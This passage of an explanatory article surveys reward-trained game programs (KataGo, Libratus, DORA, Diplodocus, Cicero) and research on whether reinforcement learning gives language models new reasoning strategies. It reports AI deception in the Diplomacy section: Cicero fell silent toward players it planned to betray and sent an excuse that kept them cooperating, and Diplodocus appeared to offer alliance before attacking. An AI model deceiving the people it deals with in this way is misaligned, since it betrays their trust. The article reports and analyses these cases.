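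The original attack's win rate fell much more slowly, from 97% to 72%, as KataGo's search increased from 4,096 simulations to 10 million. The drop from 82% at 1 million to 72% at 10 million could be chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games. At 10 million simulations, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so few users could defend themselves this way.

Attackers trained for longer also keep winning even when the program searches heavily. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network becomes superhuman at 64 simulations per move. The May 2024 network used about a thousand times as many and still lost 56% of its games to the newest ring attacker.

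## Poker and Diplomacy: reward-trained play against people

Poker players, unlike Go players, cannot see the whole state of the game, and the seven players in the board game Diplomacy need one another's help. Researchers have used rewards to train programs for both games and then tested them against people.

### How Libratus learned poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five cards that everyone can see. There are four rounds of betting, and a player who won't match a bet must fold (give up the hand). In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their chips. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, plays this version against a single opponent.

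In poker, unlike in Go, how good an action is depends on how often a player takes it, because the cards are hidden. A bluff, which is a bet with a weak hand, works well for a player who rarely bluffs and badly for one who always does, because opponents learn to call (match the bet). A poker program therefore has to find the right probability for each action. Brown says in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the aim was a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy comes from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

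Libratus learned by playing against itself, starting from random choices and using no human games. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how it keeps a running total, called regret, for every action in every situation. The regret measures how much more the program would have won by always taking that action than it won with its own mixture of actions. After each simulated hand the total changes as follows:

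regret(a) ← regret(a) + v(a) − v̄

Here v(a) is what action a would have won, and v̄ is the average of v over all actions, weighted by their current probabilities. The program then favours actions with higher regret. In the simplest version, it plays actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret and stops playing the others.

Suppose the program has a weak hand and folds 50% of the time, calls 30% and raises 20%. Folding would earn $0, calling would lose $100 and raising would earn $50, for an average of −$20. Subtracting that average from each result gives regrets of +20, −80 and +70, so next time the program folds 22% of the time and raises 78%. The opposing copy then learns to call these raises, which makes raising less profitable and lowers the regret for raising. The strategy can swing back and forth, but its average over all the simulated hands approaches an equilibrium.

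The reward rule for the three-move position also uses the difference v(a) − v̄, but multiplies it by the probability that the policy plays the move. Libratus doesn't need that factor because it can simulate the actions it did not choose. With exact win rates, the simplest version of regret learning would raise move C from 0.01% to 98% in one step, whereas the reward rule needs millions of updates.

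The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus first solved a smaller version that treats similar bets, and in later rounds similar hands, as identical. From the third betting round on, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. Libratus contains no neural network, as Brown explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown*, although Dharna and colleagues say it does.

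### The match and the overbets

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It beat each of them individually and finished about $1.77 million ahead in virtual chips, an average of $14.70 a hand in a game where the larger of the two compulsory opening bets was $100. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for the overall win.

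Every night the professionals received a record of the day's hands, including Libratus's private cards, which they could study for weaknesses. By the sixth day they had narrowed the gap to $50,000, according to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). They then tried reraising almost every hand and lost heavily. Overnight, Libratus also computed better responses to the bet sizes that the professionals used most and that its prepared strategy covered poorly. The match doesn't rule out an opponent who could exploit Libratus, and Brown and Sandholm could calculate its worst-case losses only for smaller versions of poker.

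The size of some of Libratus's bets surprised the professionals most. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot (the chips already at stake) and the whole pot, but Libratus sometimes bet as much as 20 times the pot. Sandholm said that players typically considered such overbets "really bad moves". According to Live Science, he explained that they make sense with very strong hands and with the weakest ones.

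A simplified example shows why. The pot is $100, and all the cards are out. The bettor has an unbeatable hand 25% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, while the opponent always has a hand in between. The bettor always bets the unbeatable hands and bluffs with just enough of the worthless ones that the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. The opponent calls just often enough that bluffing gains nothing.

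| Bet | Bluffs for every 100 strong hands | How often the opponent calls | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not applicable | $25.00 |
| $50 | 33 | 67% | $33.33 |
| $100 | 50 | 50% | $37.50 |
| $1,000 | 91 | 9% | $47.73 |

The largest bet earns the most, but only with the right number of bluffs. If a player bet $1,000 only with strong hands, the opponent would always fold, and the player's earnings would fall back to $25. In real hands the opponent sometimes has the best cards, so overbets are right less often than in this example.

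Brown said on Imbue's podcast that top players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with weak players, who go all in for no reason. That was a good reason to avoid overbetting the way weak players did, but little evidence against balanced overbets. He also said that the designers added very large bets to Libratus's options at the last minute and didn't expect the program to use them. Without that decision, self-play could not have discovered the overbets.

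Brown says overbets have since become common in high-level poker, and there is some evidence for this from outside the team. Slashdot's *How AI Conquered Poker* quotes a New York Times account of Koon, a professional who trains with poker-solving software and has learned that bets of two or three times the pot are sometimes correct.

### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players control armies and fleets in Europe around the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack on an equally strong defender fails, but a second unit, including another player's, can support the attack. Players therefore make little progress without allies, although only one can win outright. In the no-press version, they cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders.

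Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first used a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the enormous number of possible orders but removes the need for allies. DORA played 26 games against top players of this version and scored 78% after an adjustment for luck. Like KataGo, it still had exploitable weaknesses, and a program trained only to beat DORA won about 90% of their games.

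They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it by placing one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the programs were equally good, the single copy would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" program was trained almost the same way as DORA, but its networks first learned from human games, and it kept using the human policy to suggest moves in its training games.

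| Single copy | Six copies | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA plays well among copies of itself but worse than average among programs that play somewhat like people. The two DORA runs had the same design and training and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

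Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs settled on different conventions. Suppose two allies can attack a province together, with one moving and the other supporting. Either ally can be the one to move, but the attack fails if both move or both support. Copies that train together settle on one plan, and self-play gives them no reason to prefer the plan people use. On the podcast, Brown compares this to a car that learns to drive on the left among copies of itself and then crashes in an American city.

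This problem does not arise in two-player games of pure conflict. Such a game may have several equilibria, but an equilibrium strategy from any of them is safe against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which one the program finds. Games with more than two players don't always have the problem either. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, also learned by self-play, and it beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Sandholm had predicted in 2017, as quoted by Live Science, that top people would probably still beat the best programs at tables of five or six. Poker forbids players to cooperate, so Pluribus had no partners whose conventions it needed to know.

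### Keeping self-play close to people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for straying from human behaviour. They first trained an imitation policy τ on human games. In their next program, Diplodocus, each player then tries to maximise

u(π) − λ × Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

Here u(π) is the expected score of the player's policy π. The sum over all actions is the KL divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as the two policies become more different. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the action's expected score.

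In the three-move position, where people almost never play C although it wins 10 percentage points more often than A, the formula gives these policies:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 28.9% | 0.4% | 70.7% |
| 0.001 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

The penalty allows a move that people rarely play if the gain is large enough for the chosen λ. When Diplodocus looks ahead, it assumes that each player's λ is between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some players behave much as people do and others mainly pursue their score. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, which makes the penalty on its own play very weak. The human data therefore serve mainly to predict how the other players will behave.

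Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program that started with networks trained on human games got worse and worse at predicting human moves as it continued with ordinary self-play. In a mixed group of programs it scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. BRBot, one of the other programs they entered, had learned to play as well as possible against the pure imitation policy.

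| Program | Average score | Rank among the 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, much smaller than the gap between Diplodocus and DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results show that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level, but don't show conclusively that it is better than the best people.

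### Naval Germany and other surprises

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop a later program, described Diplodocus's play to Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets cannot really defend Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking from the west. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them.

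Playing England, Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position. As Italy in another game, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this had no tactical use, which Zijlstra took as an offer of alliance. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left a few areas lightly defended, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

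Diplodocus may not have planned the apparent deception in the last example. It looks only one turn ahead and relies on a value network for everything later. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to review games without telling them which program had played, and one noticed that Diplodocus seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. Support could have been the best order on one turn and an attack the best on a later one.

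Zijlstra worked on Cicero, which Meta built to play the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. Its planner was trained with a similar penalty, and a language model writes messages to fit the planner's intended moves. A filter then rejects messages that would harm Cicero's position. Brown says Cicero ranked second in a series of 40 games with people.

Zijlstra recalls that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans but stopped writing to players it was about to betray. A filter rejected every honest message because it would have given the plan away. Afterwards, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra suggests that people often write this after a silence, so the language model had presumably learned it from them. The silence resulted from optimising the score, and combined with the imitated excuse it often persuaded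 the other player to keep cooperating.

### Why the play looks risky

Dharna and colleagues argue that reward training favours strategies with the highest average result, while people give extra weight to the worst case, so the learned strategies feel uncomfortably risky to experts. Zijlstra's comments support this. Zijlstra now fights harder for easily defended areas such as Scandinavia, but still won't play the full German opening. The opening might improve Zijlstra's average result, but Zijlstra hates the idea of throwing away a game that would otherwise have gone well.

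Overbets fit the argument less well. Professionals avoided them mainly because they thought overbetting was a bad play, and adopted them after seeing that they worked, which suggests a mistaken belief more than a dislike of risk.

The reward also strongly affects how a program plays. AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the margin of victory, and commentators thought some of its moves too cautious. Diplodocus's reward encouraged gambling. In an unfinished game, a player's score is the square of their supply centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. A player with 10 centres, facing three opponents with 8 each, scores 34%. Suppose this player can take a gamble with two equally likely outcomes: they end up with 16 centres and each opponent with 6, or they end up with 4 and each opponent with 10. Their average number of centres would still be 10, but their average score would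 rise to 38%, so a program trained on this score should take the gamble.

Diplodocus-Low's risks did not always succeed. One reviewer called it exceptional but sometimes too aggressive for tournament play. Another found it very weak because it kept leaving its own position for adventures that usually failed. Diplodocus-High, whose play the first reviewer described as "boring", scored about the same in the tournament.

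### When human data are still necessary

AlphaGo Zero, Libratus and the two-player DORA needed no records of human play because a sound strategy in Go, heads-up poker or two-player Diplomacy works against any opponent. Human data become necessary when success depends on how people will respond, as it does in seven-player Diplomacy. For example, building a German navy is a good plan only if whoever plays France leaves Germany alone, which can't be predicted from the rules alone.

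The human model also has to be accurate where mistakes matter most. In the Imbue interview, Brown compares two models of a human driver. One is right 99% of the time but otherwise predicts that the driver will go off a bridge. The other is right 98% of the time and otherwise gets the turn signal wrong. Brown prefers the second. A program that optimises against a human model will also exploit the model's mistakes, and Bakhtin and colleagues think this is one reason BRBot did worse than Diplodocus.

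Even an accurate model only describes how people played when the data were collected. Zijlstra adopted some of Diplodocus's ideas and matched its results for a long time in one tournament. People who have lost as France to a naval Germany may attack Germany in their next game, so the program would need new games with people to keep its predictions accurate.

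## Language models: new strategies or better use of old ones

Developers start building a language model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of mostly human text. The result, called a base model, imitates human writing, as AlphaGo's first policy imitated human moves. Given a mathematics problem, it continues the page as such pages usually continue, which might be with a correct solution, a flawed one, or another problem.

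Developers can then train the base model on rewards from a program that checks its answers, much as AlphaGo was trained first to copy people's moves and then to win. Researchers disagree about whether the effect is similar. Some argue that reward training teaches models new methods, while others argue that it mostly "sharpens" them, making them more likely to give answers the base model could already produce.

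### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Much stronger models now exist, but researchers still argue about this one because DeepSeek published its training method in detail. The "Zero" means that the researchers skipped the usual supervised training on worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion weights that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, according to a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

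The training problems covered mathematics, programming and logic. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Training rewarded the model for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but not for the content of the reasoning. The team left out mathematical proofs because a simple program cannot easily check them.

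The update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has four steps.

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, drawing its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

2. A program gives each answer a reward r. To keep the example simple, suppose this is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

3. Each answer gets an advantage A, which compares it with the rest of its group:

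   A = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

4. Training changes the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the 16 answers:

   min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the changed weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training can increase the first term by making the answer more likely if A is positive, or less likely if A is negative. The function clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so training gains nothing by pushing ρ beyond that range in a single round. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and the team kept this penalty weak by setting β to 0.001. They also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the course of training.

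The table gives the advantages for groups with different numbers of correct answers.

| Correct answers out of 16 | A of each correct answer | A of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | None |

The group average serves the same purpose as the policy's average reward in the rule for the three-move position. An older method, PPO, estimates the average reward with a value network. That network is usually about as large as the model and has to predict the final reward from a half-written answer that the model may later revise.

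The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, because no answer did better than the others. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, as move C did, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers contains one. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, so it wrote about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run.

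### Higher scores and longer reasoning

The AIME is a hard American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are far above the average for human competitors.

The model's answers also grew steadily longer and contained more checking and more alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In one solution, the model squared both sides of an equation and rearranged it, then stopped, remarked on an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. Nobody had rewarded this behaviour directly, but a model that catches its own mistakes reaches the correct answer more often, so rewarding correct answers favours it.

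Guo and colleagues call this development "self-evolution", but three details make it look less spontaneous. From the start, the prompt had asked for reasoning. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team raised the limit on length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. And according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models.

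R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, the team had people rewrite some of this reasoning in a conversational style, then used a language model to rewrite more of it the same way. They trained the base model on thousands of these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The scores below are in percent.

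| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after imitating the rewritten examples | After more reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

Imitating a few thousand examples took the base model from 15.6% to 59.0% on the AIME. So few examples can't have taught it much mathematics, which suggests that it mainly lacked the habit of reasoning at length. (R1-Zero had produced the examples, so reward training had found that habit first.)

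The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the other two tests, and the team also found that a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. Making the reasoning easier for people to read may therefore have lowered performance, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their scores to isolate that effect.

### Counting attempts

In their 2025 essay on the "era of experience," Silver and Sutton predict that agents learning mostly from their own experience will go beyond what human data can teach. On reasoning, Guo and colleagues similarly argue that human examples limit a model that copies them, and that machines trained by reward are poised to surpass people wherever a program can reliably check the result.

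If this applies to current language models, reward training should let a model solve problems that its base model could not. A single attempt is a poor test, because a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will usually fail. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

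A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts (p = 1%) has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). If p falls from 5% to 0.1%, pass@64 falls from 96% to 6%, although the model would usually fail on a single attempt in either case.

Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, it might raise the model's chance of solving each problem from 5% to 90% on half of a test, but lower it from 5% to 0.1% on the other half.

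| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 53% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better on every benchmark when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Even a trained model that led its base by nearly 30 points on a single attempt eventually fell behind. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' typical solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training does not produce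 fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Random guessing would solve an AIME problem within 1,024 attempts with a probability of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of easy word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they suggest that luck doesn't explain the result. The programming results give further support, because guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

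A model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check its answers, so the trained models are still more useful in most settings. Yue and colleagues say that they measure the limits of a model's ability, not its practical value.

This may also be why AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation policy than with the stronger reward-trained one. Search makes many attempts and keeps the best, so a high pass@k matters more than a high pass@1.

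### Why training narrows the range

A language model uses the same weights for every question, so reinforcing an approach that works on most of the training problems probably also makes it more common on the few that need a different one. The basic reward doesn't discourage this, because 16 identical correct answers score the same as 16 different ones.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, changed the reward. They summarised each answer by averaging the network's internal activations over its tokens, and added a bonus that was larger the less an answer's summary resembled those of the other answers to the same question:

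total reward = r + β × novelty

Here β sets the size of the bonus. With ordinary GRPO, their 7-billion-weight model did worse than its starting model at large k, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. With the bonus, it kept or improved on the starting model's pass@k. On the 2024 AIME it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version solved in 256. Whether a model loses range therefore depends on how developers apply reinforcement learning. But keeping the base model's range is a smaller achievement than extending it, and pass@k alone can't show whether any of the extra solutions used a new method.

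### Problems that training fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into features that people can often interpret, to track these features through the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The features that grew most concerned arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

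The researchers then added these features to the activations of the untrained model. Its accuracy, counting only correct answers in the required format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the reward-trained model. Much of the early gain therefore came from presenting answers in a form that the checker accepted. After another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

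In a separate test with a mathematics model of the same size, Du and colleagues collected 29 GSM8K problems on which the model's most likely answer was wrong before reward training and correct after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Training had turned occasional successes into reliable ones. We can learn little from this result about problems that a base model solves once in a million attempts, because a short training run on a small model was unlikely to fix any of those.

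### A puzzle the base model never solved

ProRL, a method from Liu and colleagues (2025), applies reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite its gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles, which the base model did poorly on, as evidence that training can extend a model's abilities. They also point out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed sets of training problems, so it is hard to tell what the model learned and how.

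Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the pattern of colours on a tape. They invented a notation for programming the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion weights failed all 100 test puzzles in this family, with 128 attempts at each. If its average chance of success per attempt had been as high as 1 in 4,000, it would almost certainly have solved at least one.

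Training with the usual reward, given only when a program passes every test, failed because no program received any reward. The researchers then rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, still with almost no complete solutions. A program can pass many tests without solving the puzzle (one that accepts every tape is right about every tape it should accept), so a model trained on partial credit can settle on such programs.

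Combining the two rewards worked. The researchers gave partial credit as a warm-up, then rewarded only complete solutions. The share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

Partial credit had brought the model to the point where it occasionally wrote complete solutions, and the strict reward then gave no credit for partial ones. The model wrote 768 programs at each step, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced a complete solution about every 13 steps. In GRPO, a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so each rare success had a large effect. If training had stopped after 400 steps, it would have looked like a failure.

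Partial credit had helped in the same way in the experiments by Clay and colleagues. It is easy to assign with programming tests, but grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes much more work.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether such skills carry over to new problems, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained on separate skills could often handle harder cases and combinations of those skills. They did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

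### When a solution is already there

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense the base model already contains every solution. The disagreement is about how improbable a solution has to be before it counts as new.

Training can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before without teaching it any new steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts give it about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the problem in about 36% of attempts.

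This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Du and colleagues tested problems that the base model already solved about a quarter of the time, while Sun and colleagues tested puzzles it almost never solved. Better use of steps the model already knew can explain the first result and perhaps some of the second.

### How strategies arise in controlled experiments

Three studies from June to August 2026 controlled what a model had learned before reward training began. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11, so that 9 × 4 = 36 becomes 3. It replaced the numbers with scrambled labels to stop the model from relying on ordinary arithmetic. In some problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

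Researchers taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to work forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or in either direction at random. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and working backwards suits problems that ask for the start. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

| Strategies taught | Accuracy on problems of 2–5 steps, before reward training | Accuracy on problems of 6–9 steps, after it |
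|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | 95% or more |

The model that had learned both strategies improved mainly by learning which one to use on which problem, whereas before it had picked at random. The models that had learned one strategy became better at carrying it out on long problems but never developed the other, and they made essentially no progress on the type of problem their strategy didn't suit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear in any of their runs.

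Selection can also look like a change in a model's general habits. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model reasoned forwards about 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's model may have come to backtrack more often for the same reason. On this account, the base model could already write "wait" and reconsider, and training made it do so more often because this helped on hard problems.

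Amplification doesn't need a meaningful reward. Earlier research found that random rewards could improve the mathematics scores of one family of models. Clay and colleagues trace this to the training questions. If they are all mathematics problems that the model usually gets right, most random rewards go to correct answers and reinforce them. With a broad mixture of questions, random rewards make the model worse. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward.

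Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did find new procedures. They trained a small network from scratch to reduce a long string of letters to a single letter by applying fixed rewriting rules. For example, one rule might change "ae" to "c" and another might change "bc" to "a". Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check every step the model wrote.

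They also limited answer length, so that the step-by-step route was too long for harder problems. The base model had 1,024 attempts at each problem, with 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. It solved 10 problems at the easiest level, 3 and 1 at the next two, and none of the 32 at the hardest two. After training that rewarded only the correct final letter, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

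The trained model had learned to combine steps. The two rules above turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a", but the model went from "bae" to "a" in one step. It also learned to apply separate rules to different parts of a string at once. Its earlier training had included no combined steps. At first its successful answers mostly used the original rules. Combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500. By then the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

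Some shortcuts were invalid. The reward covered only the final letter, so a correct answer could contain an illegal rewrite. The researchers compared GRPO with a form of imitation that trains the model only on its own successful answers. The imitation method improved faster at first but then stalled, and it produced many more illegal rewrites.

The difference lies in what each method does with failures. Imitation of successes copies everything in a successful answer, including its mistakes. GRPO also lowers the probability of whatever appears in the failed answers. Its push on any feature of an answer, such as one particular rewrite, is proportional to

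(share of correct answers with the feature) − (share of wrong answers with the feature)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and an illegal rewrite appears in 1 of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 wrong ones. The push on the rewrite is its rate among correct answers minus its rate among wrong ones, 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO makes it rarer. Training the model to imitate the 4 correct answers would instead teach it the rewrite.

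The researchers repeated the main experiment with an existing language model of 4 billion weights, training it to simplify logical circuits. It also learned valid shortcuts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training, and it could use them with new variables.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether reward training creates new strategies, but their conditions differed. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' study, the length limit kept the known route from earning the reward on hard problems, which gave shortcuts an advantage they did not have in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained for far longer, and the earlier experiments, at 500 to 1,000 training steps, may have ended too soon. The shortcuts combined steps that the model already had, whereas the one-strategy models would have needed a different approach to the problem,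 and nothing in their training rewarded the early stages of finding one.

Schut and colleagues said something similar about AlphaZero's chess, where a concept combined familiar elements in a new way. Move 37 also fits this description, since the shoulder hit was a standard move that AlphaGo played on an unusual line.

### A language model that learned Go

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to play Go and explain its moves in words. They report that it performs at the level of professional players and scores 88.6% on their own benchmark. A program trained to imitate the strongest human players scored 87.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general language model they tested, scored 34.3%.

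The benchmark has 1,000 positions and counts a move as correct if it is among KataGo's candidates, of which there can be up to ten. It does not measure how often LoGos wins. A program that imitates beginners scores 67.4%, so about 20 points separate a beginner from a top player. A player could also match KataGo's candidates almost every time and still lose through a few terrible moves. The games that Ma and colleagues had LoGos play against other programs are therefore a better test of its strength.

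Unlike AlphaGo Zero, LoGos learned Go largely from another program, KataGo. Its supervised training used 10 million positions that KataGo had analysed, along with 100,000 commentaries and general reasoning examples. The rewards in the next stage also came from KataGo. A well-formed answer earned up to 1 for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, up to 0.6 for the rest of its top ten and 0.1 for any other move. Answers also earned more for an accurate estimate of the chance of winning.

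This second stage raised the benchmark score from between 60% and 70% to over 88%, so reinforcement learning contributed a great deal. But models that started with reinforcement learning, without the supervised Go training, never reached the beginner's score. If LoGos had found a move better than all of KataGo's candidates, it would have earned a reward of 0.1. A reward that measures agreement with an expert, even a superhuman one, does not favor discoveries like Move 37.

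Strong amateurs accepted 218 of 226 moves, but of the explanations for those 218, they found only 121 correct, 37 wrong and 60 too vague to judge. The reward had depended on the move and the estimated chance of winning, so this stage had not trained the model to explain moves correctly.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and the largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. R1-Zero had 671 billion, although it used 37 billion for each token. Researchers use small open models because they can inspect and retrain them, and can sample thousands of answers with little compute.

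Positive findings are a better guide to more capable AI than negative ones. Reward training made a small model solve a family of puzzles that it had failed in thousands of attempts, which disproves any general claim that such training can only sharpen existing abilities. There is no obvious reason why a larger model with more training couldn't do the same. A failure to find new strategies in 1,000 steps with a small model, however, may reflect the short training, the narrow set of problems or the lack of partial credit. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and they expect better results from larger-scale training and tasks with many rounds of interaction.

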